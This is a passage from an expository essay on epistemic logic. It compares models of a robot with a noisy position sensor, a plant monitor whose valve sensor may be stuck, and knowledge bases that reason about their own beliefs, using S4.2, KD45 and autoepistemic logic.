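In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern rejects describing worlds by position alone and gives each world an objective part, such as the robot's position, and a subjective part, such as the sensor reading. The robot cannot distinguish two worlds if their subjective parts are the same, so indistinguishability is again an equivalence relation.

To rework the example, let each world be a pair (x, r), where x is the position and r the reading, and let the sensor be wrong by at most 1. The robot knows its reading and knows this limit on the error:

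| Reading | Possible positions | Does it know p? | Does it know whether it knows p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8, 9, 10 | no | yes |
| 10 | 9, 10, 11 | no | yes |
| 11 | 10, 11, 12 | yes | yes |
| 12 | 11, 12, 13 | yes | yes |

The robot's position no longer determines what it knows. At position 11 with a reading of 11, it knows p, knows that it knows p, and so on at every level. At position 11 with a reading of 10, it does not know p, and it knows that it doesn't. It also knows p at position 10 with a reading of 11.

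Williamson's premise about the robot's limits, that a robot at n never knows that it isn't at n − 1, is false here. At position 12 with a reading of 13, the robot knows that it isn't at 11. Halpern makes the same point with a robot that tastes coffee. If a cup contains n grains of sugar, the robot's sensor gives a whole number from (n − 4)/10 to (n + 4)/10, with both bounds rounded down. A cup with 16 grains can give a reading of 2, which rules out 15 grains.

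Halpern also explains why perception looks intransitive. Because the same cup can give readings that differ by 1, the robot reports two cups as equally sweet whenever their readings differ by at most 1. In his example, cups with 5, 15 and 25 grains always give readings of 0, 1 and 2, respectively. The robot therefore reports the first and second cups as equally sweet, and also the second and third, but not the first and third. These reports are intransitive, even though having the same reading is a transitive relation.

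Intransitivity returns in a second way if we ask what the robot is certain to know at a given position, whatever the sensor does. At 12 the reading is 11, 12 or 13, and with any of these the robot knows p. At 11 the reading might be 10, and then the robot wouldn't know p. To know that it is certain to know p, the robot must rule out every position below 12. That takes a reading of at least 13, which it is certain to get only from position 14 onwards. Each level of knowledge now requires a position two steps higher, because the reading may be one below the position and the position one below the reading. Bonnay and Égré, in *Vagueness and Introspection*, analyse whole-number pairs like these and stress that two equivalence relations, having the same position and having the same reading, can combine into a relation that isn't transitive. Halpern shows that with a suitable choice of error the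 combined operator agrees with one that Williamson uses for "clearly", at least for claims about the objective part of the world. So a model with positions alone can correctly describe what the robot is certain to know, as judged by someone who sees its position but not its reading.

Programmers need both descriptions. In an example that *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) adapts from earlier work, the environment pushes a robot along an endless track, at most one position at a time, and the robot must halt at 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor is again wrong by at most 1. The solution is to halt at the first reading of 3 or more, which is exactly when the robot knows that its position is at least 2. It may know this as early as position 2 and must know it by position 4, so it always halts in time. Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations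 for epistemic synthesis*, describe a similar robot and give two possible runs. In one, the robot reads 3 at position 2 and halts there, and in the other, it reads 2 at positions 2 and 3 and halts only at 4.

Bonnay and Égré's third approach keeps the positions as worlds and the intransitive relation between them but changes the truth condition for nested formulas. In their "centered" semantics, a second K quantifies over the worlds accessible from the original world instead of those accessible from a neighbour. At position 11, KKp is then true because Kp is true there, and both introspection axioms are valid. The match between positive introspection and transitivity therefore depends on the standard truth condition. Bonnay and Égré prove that their semantics agrees with a version of Halpern's two-part worlds, so changing the truth condition has much the same effect as including the sensor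 reading in each world.

### How exactly can a robot read its own state?

Halpern's reply assumes that the robot has exact access to its reading. Williamson objects to such assumptions in theories of human knowledge. He argues that even if a perfect image of the clock formed in someone's brain, the person would still have to tell where the hand in the image was pointing. Likewise, the state of a person's body determines their blood pressure exactly, but they still need to measure it. Halpern allows that a fault in a robot's vision system might make it "read" 1 when the sensor shows 2. His model can handle this if the subjective state contains the number the robot received, but then we can ask whether the robot has exact access to that number.

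A robot can usually read its own digital register exactly. An eight-bit register holds one of 256 patterns, and the circuits that read it treat each voltage as 0 or 1, so small electrical variations do not change the value the program reads. The test "is the reading at least 11?" gives "yes" for 11 and "no" for 10, with no uncertain region between them. If the routine that decides whether the robot knows p and the routine that acts on that knowledge run this same test on the same value, they get the same result. The results can differ if a memory fault flips a bit, or if the sensor overwrites an 11 with a 10 after the first routine has run and before the second. Copying the value once and giving the copy to both routines prevents the second problem.

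An exact test also blocks a step in the argument from safety. On a more careful version of the safety condition, a belief is safe if its holder could not easily have held it *falsely*. When the reading is 11, the robot believes that it knows p. When the reading is 10, it neither knows p nor believes that it does, so it has no false belief in that nearby case. *Are We Luminous* defends Williamson's appeals to safety, but argues that they yield a margin for error only with the empirical assumption that certain dispositions structure the beliefs of creatures like us. We can check such an assumption against a robot's design. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, raises the related objection that Williamson must assume that a condition and one's beliefs about it can fail to match even under ideal reflection. If a robot's belief that it knows p consists in the register's holding at least 11,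 the belief can't fail to match the condition.

The robot's state may instead be spread over many numbers. Suppose a trained neural network turns a camera image into 500 numbers, none of which alone gives the position. The computer still stores each number exactly, but a monitor that checks what the robot knows has to compute a summary of them, and the summary can be wrong.

For example, suppose the steering routine effectively acts on a position estimate r, accurate to within 1 as before, and the monitor has a summary s of r, also accurate to within 1. The steering routine knows p when r is at least 11. The monitor can be sure that it knows p only when s is at least 12. If r and s are both 11, the steering routine knows p, but the monitor can't tell whether it does, because an s of 11 is also consistent with an r of 10.

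If we count the two routines as one robot, it knows p without knowing that it knows p, even though each routine separately satisfies S5. Positive introspection fails because the two K's in KKp refer to different parts of the machine. A monitor that received all 500 numbers and repeated the steering routine's computation would need no margin for error. Whether trained networks can read their own states this well is an empirical question, discussed in the section on language models.

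### Knowledge under normal conditions

Some philosophers defend positive introspection with a different account of knowledge. On this account, a state indicates p if, under normal conditions, being in that state implies p, and conditions are in fact normal. Someone knows p if their belief state indicates p. With s for "the robot is in this state", N for "conditions are normal" and □ for "in all worlds", the definition is

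□(N → (s → p)) ∧ N.

Let s be a reading of 11, and call conditions normal when the sensor is wrong by at most 1. In every normal world with this reading, the position is at least 10, so in normal conditions the robot knows p. It also knows that it knows p. The first part of the definition is about all worlds, so if it is true in one world, it is true in all of them. The second part, N, is true in every normal world by definition. The whole formula is therefore true in every normal world with a reading of 11, so the state indicates that it indicates p.

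Daniel Greco defended positive introspection along these lines in *The Journal of Philosophy* (2014), and Robert Stalnaker gives a similar account in which "channel conditions" replace normal conditions. Williamson objects that what counts as normal can itself vary from world to world. When it had only just become normal for women to vote, it may not yet have been normal for this to be normal. Positive introspection for knowledge then depends on an analogous principle for normality, that whatever is normally true is normally normally true. In *Higher order ignorance inside the margins* (2019), Carter also finds this assumption in Greco's account and calls it implausible.

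The objection is weaker for a robot whose designer writes "wrong by at most 1" into the specification, because the standard is then the same in every world. It is as strong as before if the robot sets its own standard, for example by recalibrating its sensor against recent readings.

*KK is Wrong Because We Say So* (Hawthorne and Goldstein, 2024) argues against positive introspection without using margins for error. Suppose Dudley says that he knows p but does not have a hundred levels of knowledge of it. If positive introspection were true, he would know that he had all hundred levels, so he would not deny it. The argument applies to a robot only if its output reflects what it knows. A designer can ascribe every level of knowledge to a robot that prints Dudley's sentence, because ascribed knowledge depends on the robot's state, not its output.

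So far the sensor's normal error has had a fixed limit. The errors of many real sensors follow a bell curve, so large errors are rare but always possible. No reading then rules out any position, and if a world is accessible whenever the sensor gives the same reading there, the robot knows nothing about where it is.

Goodman and Salow (2021), in *Knowledge from Probability*, avoid this result by letting knowledge rule out worlds that the evidence does not strictly exclude. They rank the worlds compatible with a reading by how normal they are. In this example, worlds with smaller sensor errors are more normal. They give two definitions of accessibility for knowledge, both of which leave open every world compatible with the robot's beliefs and every world at least as normal as the actual one. The definition named after Williamson, unlike the one named after Stalnaker, also leaves open worlds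 that are only slightly less normal than the actual one.

To compare them, let the position be any real number and let the standard deviation of the error be one step. Goodman and Salow measure how typical an error is by the probability of one at least as large. With their threshold of about 95.45 per cent, the robot believes that the error is at most two steps, and one world is sufficiently less normal than another if its error is at most 4.55 per cent as typical. This gives the following limits:

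| Actual error | Largest error left open (Stalnaker) | Largest error left open (Williamson) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | about 2.4 |
| 2 | 2 | about 3.1 |
| 3 | 3 | about 3.8 |

Suppose the reading is 12 and the robot is at 12. Under both definitions, it knows that its position is at least 10. Under Stalnaker's definition, it would also know this at every other position it cannot exclude, so it knows that it knows. Under Williamson's, it cannot exclude position 13. There the error would be 1 and the robot could not exclude a position of about 9.6, so it would not know that its position is at least 10. It therefore does not know that it knows, even though it has exact access to its reading. If errors have no upper limit, including the reading in the world is not enough to guarantee positive introspection.

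Goodman and Salow stay neutral between the two definitions in this paper, although Williamson counts them among the defenders of positive introspection. In this example, Stalnaker's definition gives a reflexive and transitive accessibility relation. The relation is also convergent, because a world with no error is accessible from every world with the same reading, so the axioms of S4.2 hold. Negative introspection fails. If the error is 3, the robot does not know that the error is at most 2, but it has not excluded a world in which the sensor is accurate and the robot does know this.

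## A monitor that cannot detect its own sensor's failure

The designer of the robot on the track knew how its sensor normally errs. A sensor can also fail altogether while its output still looks normal. Suppose that a monitor in a chemical plant learns about a valve from a single sensor, which reports "open" or "closed". The report is now "closed", and there are two worlds to consider:

- In *good*, the sensor works and the valve is closed.
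- In *bad*, the sensor is stuck at "closed" and the valve is open.

The monitor's memory is the same in both. If the designer ascribed knowledge by internal state, as with the processor, each world would be accessible from the other and S5 would hold. But it is also natural to say that a monitor with a working sensor knows the position of the valve, and this calls for a different relation. A working sensor reports "closed" only when the valve is closed, so in *good* the report rules out *bad*. A stuck sensor reports "closed" whatever the valve does, so in *bad* the report rules out nothing:

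```
┌──────────────┐        ┌──────────────┐
│     bad      │ ─────► │     good     │
│  valve open  │        │ valve closed │
└──────────────┘        └──────────────┘
```

Each world also has an arrow to itself. The relation has these properties:

- It is reflexive, because of those arrows.
- It is transitive. The only arrow out of *good* returns to *good*, so two steps never lead anywhere that one step does not.
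- It is not symmetric, because *good* is accessible from *bad* but *bad* is not accessible from *good*.
- It is not Euclidean. Both worlds are accessible from *bad*, so *bad* would have to be accessible from *good*.

Let p be "the valve is closed". In *bad* the monitor does not know p, since p is false there. But it has not ruled out *good*, where it does know p, so it does not know that it does not know p. Negative introspection therefore fails. The symmetry axiom fails for "the valve is open", which is true in *bad*. The monitor has not ruled out that the valve is open, but it does not know that it has not ruled this out, because in *good* it knows the valve is closed.

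### Arguments from undetected error

Philosophers use more extreme cases of the same kind. The textbook *Logic 2: Modal Logic* compares a person who has hands with a brain in a vat that has the same experiences. The person knows they have hands, which rules out being a brain in a vat. The brain knows little except what its experiences are like, so it can't rule out being an ordinary person. To restore symmetry, we would have to deny that the person knows they have hands, or claim that the brain knows it isn't an ordinary person.

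A second argument in the textbook starts from belief and does not depend on which worlds a working sensor excludes. Suppose that misleading evidence makes the monitor believe that the valve is closed when it is open, and that the monitor also believes that it knows the valve is closed. If its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe that it doesn't know this. Since it believes whatever it knows, it does not know that it doesn't know this either. *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief* (Aucher, 2014) gives the example of a professor who is certain that a colleague's seminar is on Thursday when it is on Tuesday. Negative introspection would imply that she knows that she doesn't know the seminar is on Thursday.

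Symmetry has had a defender who had machines in mind. In 2006 Floridi proposed a logic of "being informed" that keeps factivity and the symmetry axiom but drops positive introspection, and he expected it to apply to computers and robots. Aucher reports an objection by Wheeler, based on a theorem of that logic:

K(q → Kp) → (⟨K⟩q → p)

Let q be "the sensor works". In *bad*, the monitor knows that if the sensor works, it knows that the valve is closed. It also has not ruled out that the sensor works. The theorem then implies that the valve is closed, which is false. With symmetry, the valve would have to be closed just because the monitor had not ruled out a working sensor.

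If a monitor doesn't know that the valve is open, negative introspection requires it to know that it doesn't know this. That knowledge is compatible with the valve being open or closed. The requirement is easy to confuse with a stronger one, because in English "the monitor doesn't know that the valve is open" suggests that the valve *is* open. If we call a system ignorant of a claim when the claim is true and the system doesn't know it, then no system can know that it is ignorant of a particular claim, even a processor that satisfies S5. To know "the valve is open and I don't know that it is", the monitor would have to know that the valve is open, and then it would not be ignorant.

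### What the monitor believes

We can compute the monitor's beliefs from its knowledge using the definition derived in the background section. The system believes p if and only if, for all it knows, it knows p, so Bel p is equivalent to ⟨K⟩Kp.

Take any claim q about the plant. In *good*, the only accessible world is *good* itself, so Kq and ⟨K⟩Kq are true there exactly when q is. In *bad*, ⟨K⟩Kq is true exactly when Kq is true in *good* or in *bad*. Kq can be true in either world only if q is true in *good*, and if q is true in *good*, Kq is true there too. So in both worlds the monitor believes exactly what is true in *good*. The belief relation has one arrow from *good* to itself and one from *bad* to *good*.

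This is the two-world frame from the background section that is serial, transitive and Euclidean but not reflexive. Belief therefore obeys KD45 and can be false.

| Formula | In *good* | In *bad* |
|---|---|---|
| p (the valve is closed) | true | false |
| Kp | true | false |
| K¬Kp | false | false |
| Bel p | true | true |
| Bel Kp | true | true |
| K Bel p | true | true |

As expected from its memory, the monitor has the same beliefs in both worlds, but its knowledge depends on whether the sensor works.

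Stalnaker's *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006) states, without proof, a general rule for finding the belief relation, and Aucher proves it. The rule is that a world is accessible for belief if it is accessible for knowledge from every world the system has not ruled out. In *bad*, the monitor has ruled out neither world, and only *good* is accessible for knowledge from both.

All of this describes the monitor from outside. Aucher distinguishes such a description from an internal one, which models the situation as the agent would, and reports that the logic of belief is S5 in the internal case. If the monitor stored a model containing only the worlds compatible with its beliefs, *good* would be the only world in it, and every belief would be true in that model.

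### Stalnaker's combined logic

Stalnaker's system starts with S4 for knowledge and adds five axioms about belief:

| Axiom | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| Bel p → ¬Bel ¬p | The system does not believe both a claim and its negation |
| Kp → Bel p | It believes whatever it knows |
| Bel p → K Bel p | If it believes something, it knows that it does |
| ¬Bel p → K¬Bel p | If it does not believe something, it knows that it does not |
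| Bel p → Bel Kp | If it believes something, it believes that it knows it |

The monitor satisfies all five. In particular, it knows what it does and does not believe, because its beliefs are the same in every world it has not ruled out.

Only the first axiom is about belief alone, but Klein, Roy and Gratzl (2018) prove in *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* that belief in this system obeys exactly KD45. They also prove that the third axiom in the table is redundant, and that the whole system is equivalent to S4.2 for knowledge plus the definition of Bel p as ⟨K⟩Kp.

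Textbooks often leave out the proof that S4.2 is sound and complete for reflexive, transitive and convergent frames, meaning that its theorems are exactly the formulas valid on all such frames. In *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL*, Gamboa Guzman and Rozier (2024) wrote a proof that a computer can check, partly because engineers use logics of knowledge to detect faults in critical systems. The proof was harder than for S4 or S5 because convergence requires a further world to exist, which the proof has to construct, whereas the other properties only require arrows between worlds already given.

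In the monitor's frame, that further world is *good*, which is accessible from every world. Adding a second sensor can break convergence. Suppose it sits on the same valve and reports "open" while the first reports "closed". In one world only the first sensor works, in a second only the second works, and in a third neither works. If a working sensor always gives the monitor knowledge, then the monitor knows in the first world that the valve is closed, and in the second that it is open. In the third world, the monitor has ruled out neither of the others, so by the definition of belief it believes both that the valve is closed and that it is open. The designer can avoid this by deciding that conflicting reports give no knowledge, and drawing arrows in both directions between all three worlds.

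Stalnaker accepts positive introspection for knowledge only provisionally. Klein and colleagues drop it and find that the effect on belief depends on how we introduce belief. If we keep the five axioms, belief still obeys exactly KD45. If we instead only define Bel p as ⟨K⟩Kp and keep factivity and the extra axiom of S4.2, a system can believe two claims without believing their conjunction.

For example, when the robot that cannot rule out neighbouring positions is at position 11, it believes that its position is at most 11, because it has not ruled out being at 10, where it would know this. It also believes that its position is at least 11, because it has not ruled out being at 12, where it would know that. But it does not believe that it is at exactly 11, because there is no position at which it would know this. Klein and colleagues show that such beliefs can't be read as high probabilities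 either. In their example, an agent knows that a company will hire two of n candidates, and believes of each one that she will be hired. At least one of these beliefs must have a probability of at most 2/n. For a system whose knowledge lacks positive introspection, requiring the five axioms is therefore safer than relying on the definition.

### How negative introspection makes every belief knowledge

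As the background section noted, adding negative introspection for knowledge to these axioms would make every belief knowledge, so no belief could be false. The proof takes five lines:

1. Bel p (assumption)
2. Bel Kp (from 1, because the system believes that it knows whatever it believes)
3. ¬Bel ¬Kp (from 2, by consistency)
4. ¬K¬Kp (from 3, because the system would believe ¬Kp if it knew it)
5. Kp (from 4, because by negative introspection a system that didn't know p would know ¬Kp)

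In *bad*, the first four lines hold and the fifth fails.

Lines 2 to 5 do not need the assumption that believing implies believing that one knows. They show that if the other three assumptions hold, a system that believes it knows p does know p. Such a system could be wrong about the valve's position but never about whether it knows that position. The three assumptions are therefore already too strong for a monitor that can't check its sensor.

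Aucher reviews several proposed ways to avoid this result. Voorbraak drops the principle that a system believes whatever it knows. His "objective knowledge" applies to any device that processes information, such as a thermostat or a television receiver, even if the device has no beliefs. This is close to the ascribed knowledge of the processor. Halpern keeps the principle, but only for claims that contain no operators. This blocks line 4, which applies it to ¬Kp. Aucher finds the restriction "a bit ad hoc" at first sight and thinks it most reasonable to drop negative introspection. His preference assumes that belief means conviction, since otherwise one could also drop the step from line 1 to line 2.

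### Does believing imply believing that one knows?

Klein and colleagues call this probably the most controversial of Stalnaker's axioms. In *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief*, Bjorndahl and Özgün (2017) point out that English speakers use "believe" for quite different attitudes. Someone can say they believe Mary is in her office and add that they aren't sure, while someone who says they believe nothing travels faster than light may be expressing certainty and would probably also claim to know it. The axiom fits only the second kind of belief.

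Probabilities show how far apart the two can be for a monitor. There is a third world to consider, *lucky*, in which the sensor is stuck at "closed" and the valve happens to be closed. Suppose that the sensor is stuck 2 per cent of the time, always at "closed", and that the valve is closed half the time, whether or not the sensor works. Given a report of "closed", the probabilities are:

| World | Sensor | Valve | Probability |
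|---|---|---|---|
| *good* | works | closed | 96.1% |
| *lucky* | stuck | closed | 2.0% |
| *bad* | stuck | open | 2.0% |

The probability that the valve is closed is about 98 per cent. If the monitor knows that the valve is closed only when the sensor works, the probability that it knows this is about 96 per cent. If the monitor believes whatever is at least 97 per cent probable, it believes that the valve is closed but does not believe that it knows this.

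If belief requires a probability of 1, this monitor does not believe that the valve is closed. It would believe this if its designer had set the probability of a stuck sensor to zero, and it would then also be certain that it knows. The axiom holds in that case because the monitor treats the failure as impossible. Klein and colleagues note that KD45 is the correct logic for belief with probability 1, so KD45 by itself does not settle whether treating the failure as impossible is wise.

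A deeper objection, from Bjorndahl and Özgün, is that Stalnaker's axioms seem plausible together only because "know" shifts its meaning. One axiom says that a system believes whatever it knows, and another says that if it is certain of p, it is certain that it knows p. If knowing p means that the system's present evidence guarantees p, the first axiom is reasonable, but the second fails because the system can be certain of p without being certain that its present evidence guarantees p. If knowing p means only that some available evidence *would* guarantee p, the second axiom becomes a reasonable rule that the system should be certain of p only if it is certain that there is evidence to establish p. The first axiom then fails, because the existence of evidence that the system has not collected does not make it believe anything.

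One proposal uses separate operators for what the system knows and what it could come to know. Knowledge obeys S5, knowability obeys S4, and belief still obeys KD45. The objection assumes that a system cannot be mistaken about what evidence it has, which is fair for a monitor that reads a digital report.

Suppose that a working sensor sometimes responds to a test signal and a stuck one never does, so the test can prove that the sensor works but not that it is stuck. Before the test, the monitor does not know whether the valve is open or closed. In *good*, it could come to know that the valve is closed, because the sensor might respond. In *bad*, no possible result would establish anything about the valve. The arrows for what the monitor could come to know are therefore the same as in the original drawing, with one arrow from *bad* to *good* and none back.

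### Lucky reports and the logics above S4.2

Some logicians have proposed a weaker form of negative introspection that applies only to truths: if p is true and the system doesn't know it, then it knows that it doesn't. Adding this to S4 gives S4.4, which lies between S4.2 and S5. In an equivalent form, the axiom is

(p ∧ ⟨K⟩Kp) → Kp.

With Stalnaker's definition of belief, the characteristic axiom of S4.4 implies that every true belief is knowledge. Aucher notes that some call S4.4 the logic of true belief, and that Kutschera defended it in 1976 as the logic of knowledge.

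The frame with only *good* and *bad* satisfies this axiom, because the monitor's belief about the valve is never true by luck. Adding *lucky* gives a counterexample. All three worlds are accessible from *lucky*, as they are from *bad*, since the stuck sensor rules out none of them. In *lucky* the monitor correctly believes that the valve is closed, but it doesn't know this, because the report would have been the same with the valve open. This is a Gettier case, named after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a true and justified belief may still fall short of knowledge. The fake barns of the previous section are another. Klein and colleagues use a similar three-world frame to show that true belief is not always knowledge in Stalnaker's system.

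S4.4 results from the most generous way of turning a belief relation into a knowledge relation, which adds only an arrow from each world to itself. According to Aucher, Stalnaker also considers the strictest way, in which a single false belief makes every world accessible. The resulting logic, S4.3.2, is weaker than S4.4. This gives the right answer for the one-sensor monitor in *lucky*, where the monitor falsely believes that its sensor works. But if the monitor also had a thermometer and the valve sensor stuck, the monitor would no longer know the temperature either, however well the thermometer worked.

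A third option is to count a true belief as knowledge if no true information would make the system give it up. In *lucky*, learning that the sensor is stuck would make the system give up its belief about the valve, but it could keep a belief about the temperature. Defining knowledge this way gives S4.3, where for any two worlds accessible from a third, at least one must be accessible from the other. Stalnaker takes the condition to be sufficient for knowledge but not necessary, and settles on S4.2.

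Independent instruments give a concrete reason for that choice. Suppose the thermometer reports "normal" and can get stuck there while the tank overheats, just as the valve sensor can get stuck at "closed" while the valve is open. In a world where both have failed this way, the monitor has not ruled out a world where only the thermometer works, or one where only the valve sensor works. Neither of these two worlds is accessible from the other, because in the first the monitor knows that the temperature is normal, which is false in the second, and in the second it knows that the valve is closed, which is false in the first. So the condition for S4.3 fails. Convergence holds, because the world where both instruments work is accessible from all the others.

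### Choosing a description for the monitor

Suppose the plant should start a pump only when the valve is closed, and the designer writes the rule "start the pump if you know that the valve is closed".

Under the S5 description, *good* and *bad* are accessible from each other, so the monitor never knows that the valve is closed and always knows that it doesn't know. The rule is safe, but it never lets the pump start. The monitor can still believe, as a working assumption, that the valve is closed if the designer drops the axiom that believing something implies believing that one knows it.

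Under the S4.2 description, the monitor knows that the valve is closed whenever the sensor works, and the rule starts the pump in *good* and not in *bad*. But no program can carry out this rule, because the monitor's memory is the same in both worlds, so any test it runs gives the same answer in both. The obvious replacement is to test whether the report is "closed", but that tests what the monitor believes rather than what it knows, so a proof that the pump never starts with the valve open needs the extra premise that the sensor works.

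The S4.2 description also has the odd consequence that in *good* the monitor knows its sensor works, although it has never tested the sensor, because every world with a stuck sensor is inaccessible. A designer could try to correct this by adding an arrow from *good* to *lucky*, so that the monitor still knows the valve's position but no longer knows that the sensor works. But there is already an arrow from *lucky* to *bad*, so transitivity would require one from *good* to *bad*, and the monitor would no longer know the valve's position. Without the arrow from *good* to *bad*, the monitor would know that the valve is closed but not know that it knows, a failure of positive introspection like the robot's.

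Aucher recommends S5 where agents cannot have false beliefs, and S4.2 or S4.3 for the general case. For the pump, it is more useful to add a flow meter. If the meter gives different readings in *good* and *bad*, and cannot fail together with the valve sensor, the monitor's memory will differ between the two worlds. The monitor can then know that the valve is closed even under the S5 description, and a program can test for that knowledge.

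## A knowledge base that answers questions about its own contents

A knowledge base stores sentences and answers questions by working out what follows from them. Suppose an engineer has entered only one sentence in the plant's knowledge base, "pump 1 or pump 2 is faulty". If someone asks whether pump 1 is faulty, the knowledge base should answer that it does not know. The designer of a simple processor could prove from outside that the processor does not know something, but a knowledge base has to produce such a statement itself as an answer.

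A world is accessible if every stored sentence is true in it and the base has the same contents there as in the actual world. Suppose the base stores only "p or q", where p means that pump 1 is not working and q means that pump 2 is not working. This excludes the case where both pumps work and leaves three accessible worlds. Pump 1 works in one of them, so the base does not believe p. The same three worlds are accessible from each of the three, so the base also believes that it does not believe p. The operator is Bel because an engineer can enter a false sentence. If both pumps work, for example, the actual world is not accessible from itself. As long as the stored sentences are consistent, the relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean, and belief obeys KD45.

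Now an inspection shows that pump 1 is faulty, and the engineer adds p. Only two worlds remain accessible, and p is true in both. The base must withdraw its answer "I do not know p", although it still contains every sentence it stored before. Ordinary logic is monotonic, so new premises never invalidate a conclusion. Reasoning about one's own beliefs is nonmonotonic, because the conclusion "I do not believe p" depends on what the base lacks as well as what it contains. The old answer was correct when the base gave it, because it described the contents at that time.

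### Premises about the base's own beliefs

A knowledge base can also store sentences about its own beliefs. Davis and Morgenstern give the example of someone who has never read that Mark Twain wasn't governor of New York, but knows he wasn't because they would have heard about it if he had been. This inference relies on the premise "if I do not believe that he was governor, then he was not". Once a base stores such a premise, its beliefs and the accessible worlds depend on each other.

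Robert Moore developed autoepistemic logic in the early 1980s to deal with this circle. It asks which complete sets of beliefs an ideal reasoner could hold on the basis of given premises. *Possible World Partition Sequences* (2013) sets out the definitions. A set T of sentences is stable, in a sense due to Stalnaker, if it meets three conditions:

1. T contains everything that follows logically from sentences in T.
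2. If T contains s, it also contains Bel s.
3. If T does not contain s, it contains ¬Bel s.

Conditions 2 and 3 are positive and negative introspection, restated as conditions on a set of sentences. A stable set may contain beliefs unrelated to the premises. A stable expansion of the premises is a stable set that contains them and is grounded in them, meaning that every sentence in the set follows from the premises together with Bel s for each s in the set and ¬Bel s for each s outside it.

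A program can look for an expansion by guessing whether the base holds each belief that the premises mention, working out what follows, and checking the guess against the result. It cannot just draw one conclusion after another, because this definition refers to the finished set. *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Autoepistemic Logic* (2010) uses a finite test of this kind, due to Niemelä. The test can be finite because the sentences without Bel in a stable set determine all the others.

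Here is the check for three premises, each stored alone:

| Premise | Guess | What the premise then requires | Does the base believe p? | Stable expansion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bel p → p | believes p | p | yes | yes |
| Bel p → p | does not believe p | nothing | no | yes |
| ¬Bel p → p | believes p | nothing | no | no |
| ¬Bel p → p | does not believe p | p | yes | no |
| ¬Bel p → q | believes p | nothing | no | no |
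| ¬Bel p → q | does not believe p | q | no | yes |

The premise "If I believe p, then p" has two stable expansions. In one of them, the base believes p only because it believes p. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* (2010) notes that stable expansions need not be minimal, and this one is not, because it contains a factual belief, p, that the other lacks.

Every stable set T contains Bel p → p. If T contains p, the conditional follows from p, and if it doesn't, T contains ¬Bel p, from which the conditional also follows. The conditional is harmless as a conclusion, but storing "whatever I believe is true" as a general premise lets beliefs support themselves, so the knowledge base may believe any p that is compatible with its other premises. This is a reason to build such a system on a logic of belief without factivity, such as KD45. *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* reports that Moore's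 logic coincides with the nonmonotonic logic based on KD45.

The premise "If I do not believe p, then p" has no expansion, although it is true in any world where p is true. If the knowledge base does not believe p, then p follows from the premise. Once the base believes p, the premise no longer supports p, and nothing else does. A program that kept updating its beliefs by this premise would add and withdraw p forever.

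"If I do not believe p, then q" has exactly one expansion, in which the base believes q. The Mark Twain premise has this form, where p is "he was governor" and q is its negation. If the base later learns that he was governor, it withdraws its belief that he was not, because the premise no longer supports it.

Several premises together can also produce more than one expansion. If the base stores both ¬Bel p → q and ¬Bel q → p, it can believe p or believe q, but it has no grounds for believing both. The designer then has to choose whether the base adopts one expansion and acts on it, or reports only what all of them contain, which here includes "p or q" but neither p nor q. The second policy is more cautious and gives an outside observer's view of the base, since an observer who knows only the premises can't tell which expansion the base has adopted.

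### Saying that this is all the base knows

The nonmonotonic step can be moved out of the logic and into the description of the base. Bel(p or q) leaves open whether the base believes more, so it does not imply ¬Bel p. Levesque, in *All I Know*, extended a logic of belief with the means to say that only a certain proposition is believed. Written O, the operator has this truth condition:

- Oα is true if and only if the accessible worlds are exactly the worlds where α is true.

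Bel α requires that α be true at every accessible world. Oα also requires that every world where α is true be accessible, so the knowledge base has no information beyond α. This works only if the model includes a world for every combination of facts.

O(p or q), which says that "p or q" is all the base believes, implies both ¬Bel p and Bel ¬Bel p. When the engineer adds p, the description changes to O((p or q) and p), which implies Bel p. The logic of O is still monotonic, because the new description replaces the premise O(p or q), which is no longer true.

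*Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) reports Levesque's result that the beliefs of an agent that knows only α are exactly a stable expansion of α. The three premises in the table therefore give the same results as before. There are two ways to know only "if I believe p, then p", no way to know only "if I do not believe p, then p", and one way to know only "if I do not believe p, then q".

The operator also lets one system reason about another's beliefs. In the paper's example, all Bob knows is that Tweety is a bird and that birds typically fly. If Alice knows that this is all he knows, she can conclude that he believes Tweety can fly. She could not conclude this from a list of only some of his beliefs, since he might also believe that Tweety is a penguin.

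### Treating what is missing as false

"I do not know whether p" is a different answer from "p is false". When a railway timetable lists no train at 3.17, passengers conclude that there is none. They rely on the closed-world assumption, which Raymond Reiter introduced for databases in 1978: any basic fact that does not follow from the stored data is false. The assumption's reliability depends on how complete the data are. It may be safe for a list of pumps in the plant, but for a list of faults that inspectors have found so far, it would mean that every uninspected pump is in good order.

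With "p or q" stored, the simple form of the assumption leads to a contradiction. Neither p nor q follows, so the base would add ¬p and ¬q, which together contradict the stored sentence. Autoepistemic logic avoids this if the engineer stores the assumption as two premises, ¬Bel p → ¬p and ¬Bel q → ¬q. If the base does not believe q, it concludes ¬q, and with "p or q" it then concludes p, so its belief in p has a ground. In the same way, if it does not believe p, it concludes ¬p and then q. This gives two expansions, each with exactly one faulty pump. Neither is safe to act on, because the record gives no reason to suspect one pump over the other and does not rule out that both are faulty.

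### When the stored sentences contradict each other

Suppose one engineer enters "valve 7 is open" and another enters "valve 7 is not open". No world makes both sentences true, so no world is accessible and every sentence counts as one of the base's beliefs. The base then answers "yes" to any question, whether about pumps or arithmetic, even if its other thousand sentences are correct.

Seriality rules out inconsistent beliefs. *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* describes a consistent stable expansion as the set of sentences true throughout some non-empty set of worlds that fits the premises. The introspection axioms don't rule out inconsistency, because a relation without arrows is trivially transitive and Euclidean. The base can't detect the problem by querying itself either, because it would answer both that its beliefs are consistent and that they aren't.

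The designer must therefore check consistency or enforce it. Before storing a new sentence, the base can test whether its contents already imply the negation. If they do, it can reject the sentence or remove an older one. The base can also accept only sentences of a restricted form. A table that lists only positive facts, such as "pump 1 is faulty" and "pump 3 is faulty", is always consistent because all its entries can be true together. But such a table has no entries for working pumps, so the base has to infer that a pump works from the absence of a fault entry, which again requires the closed-world assumption.

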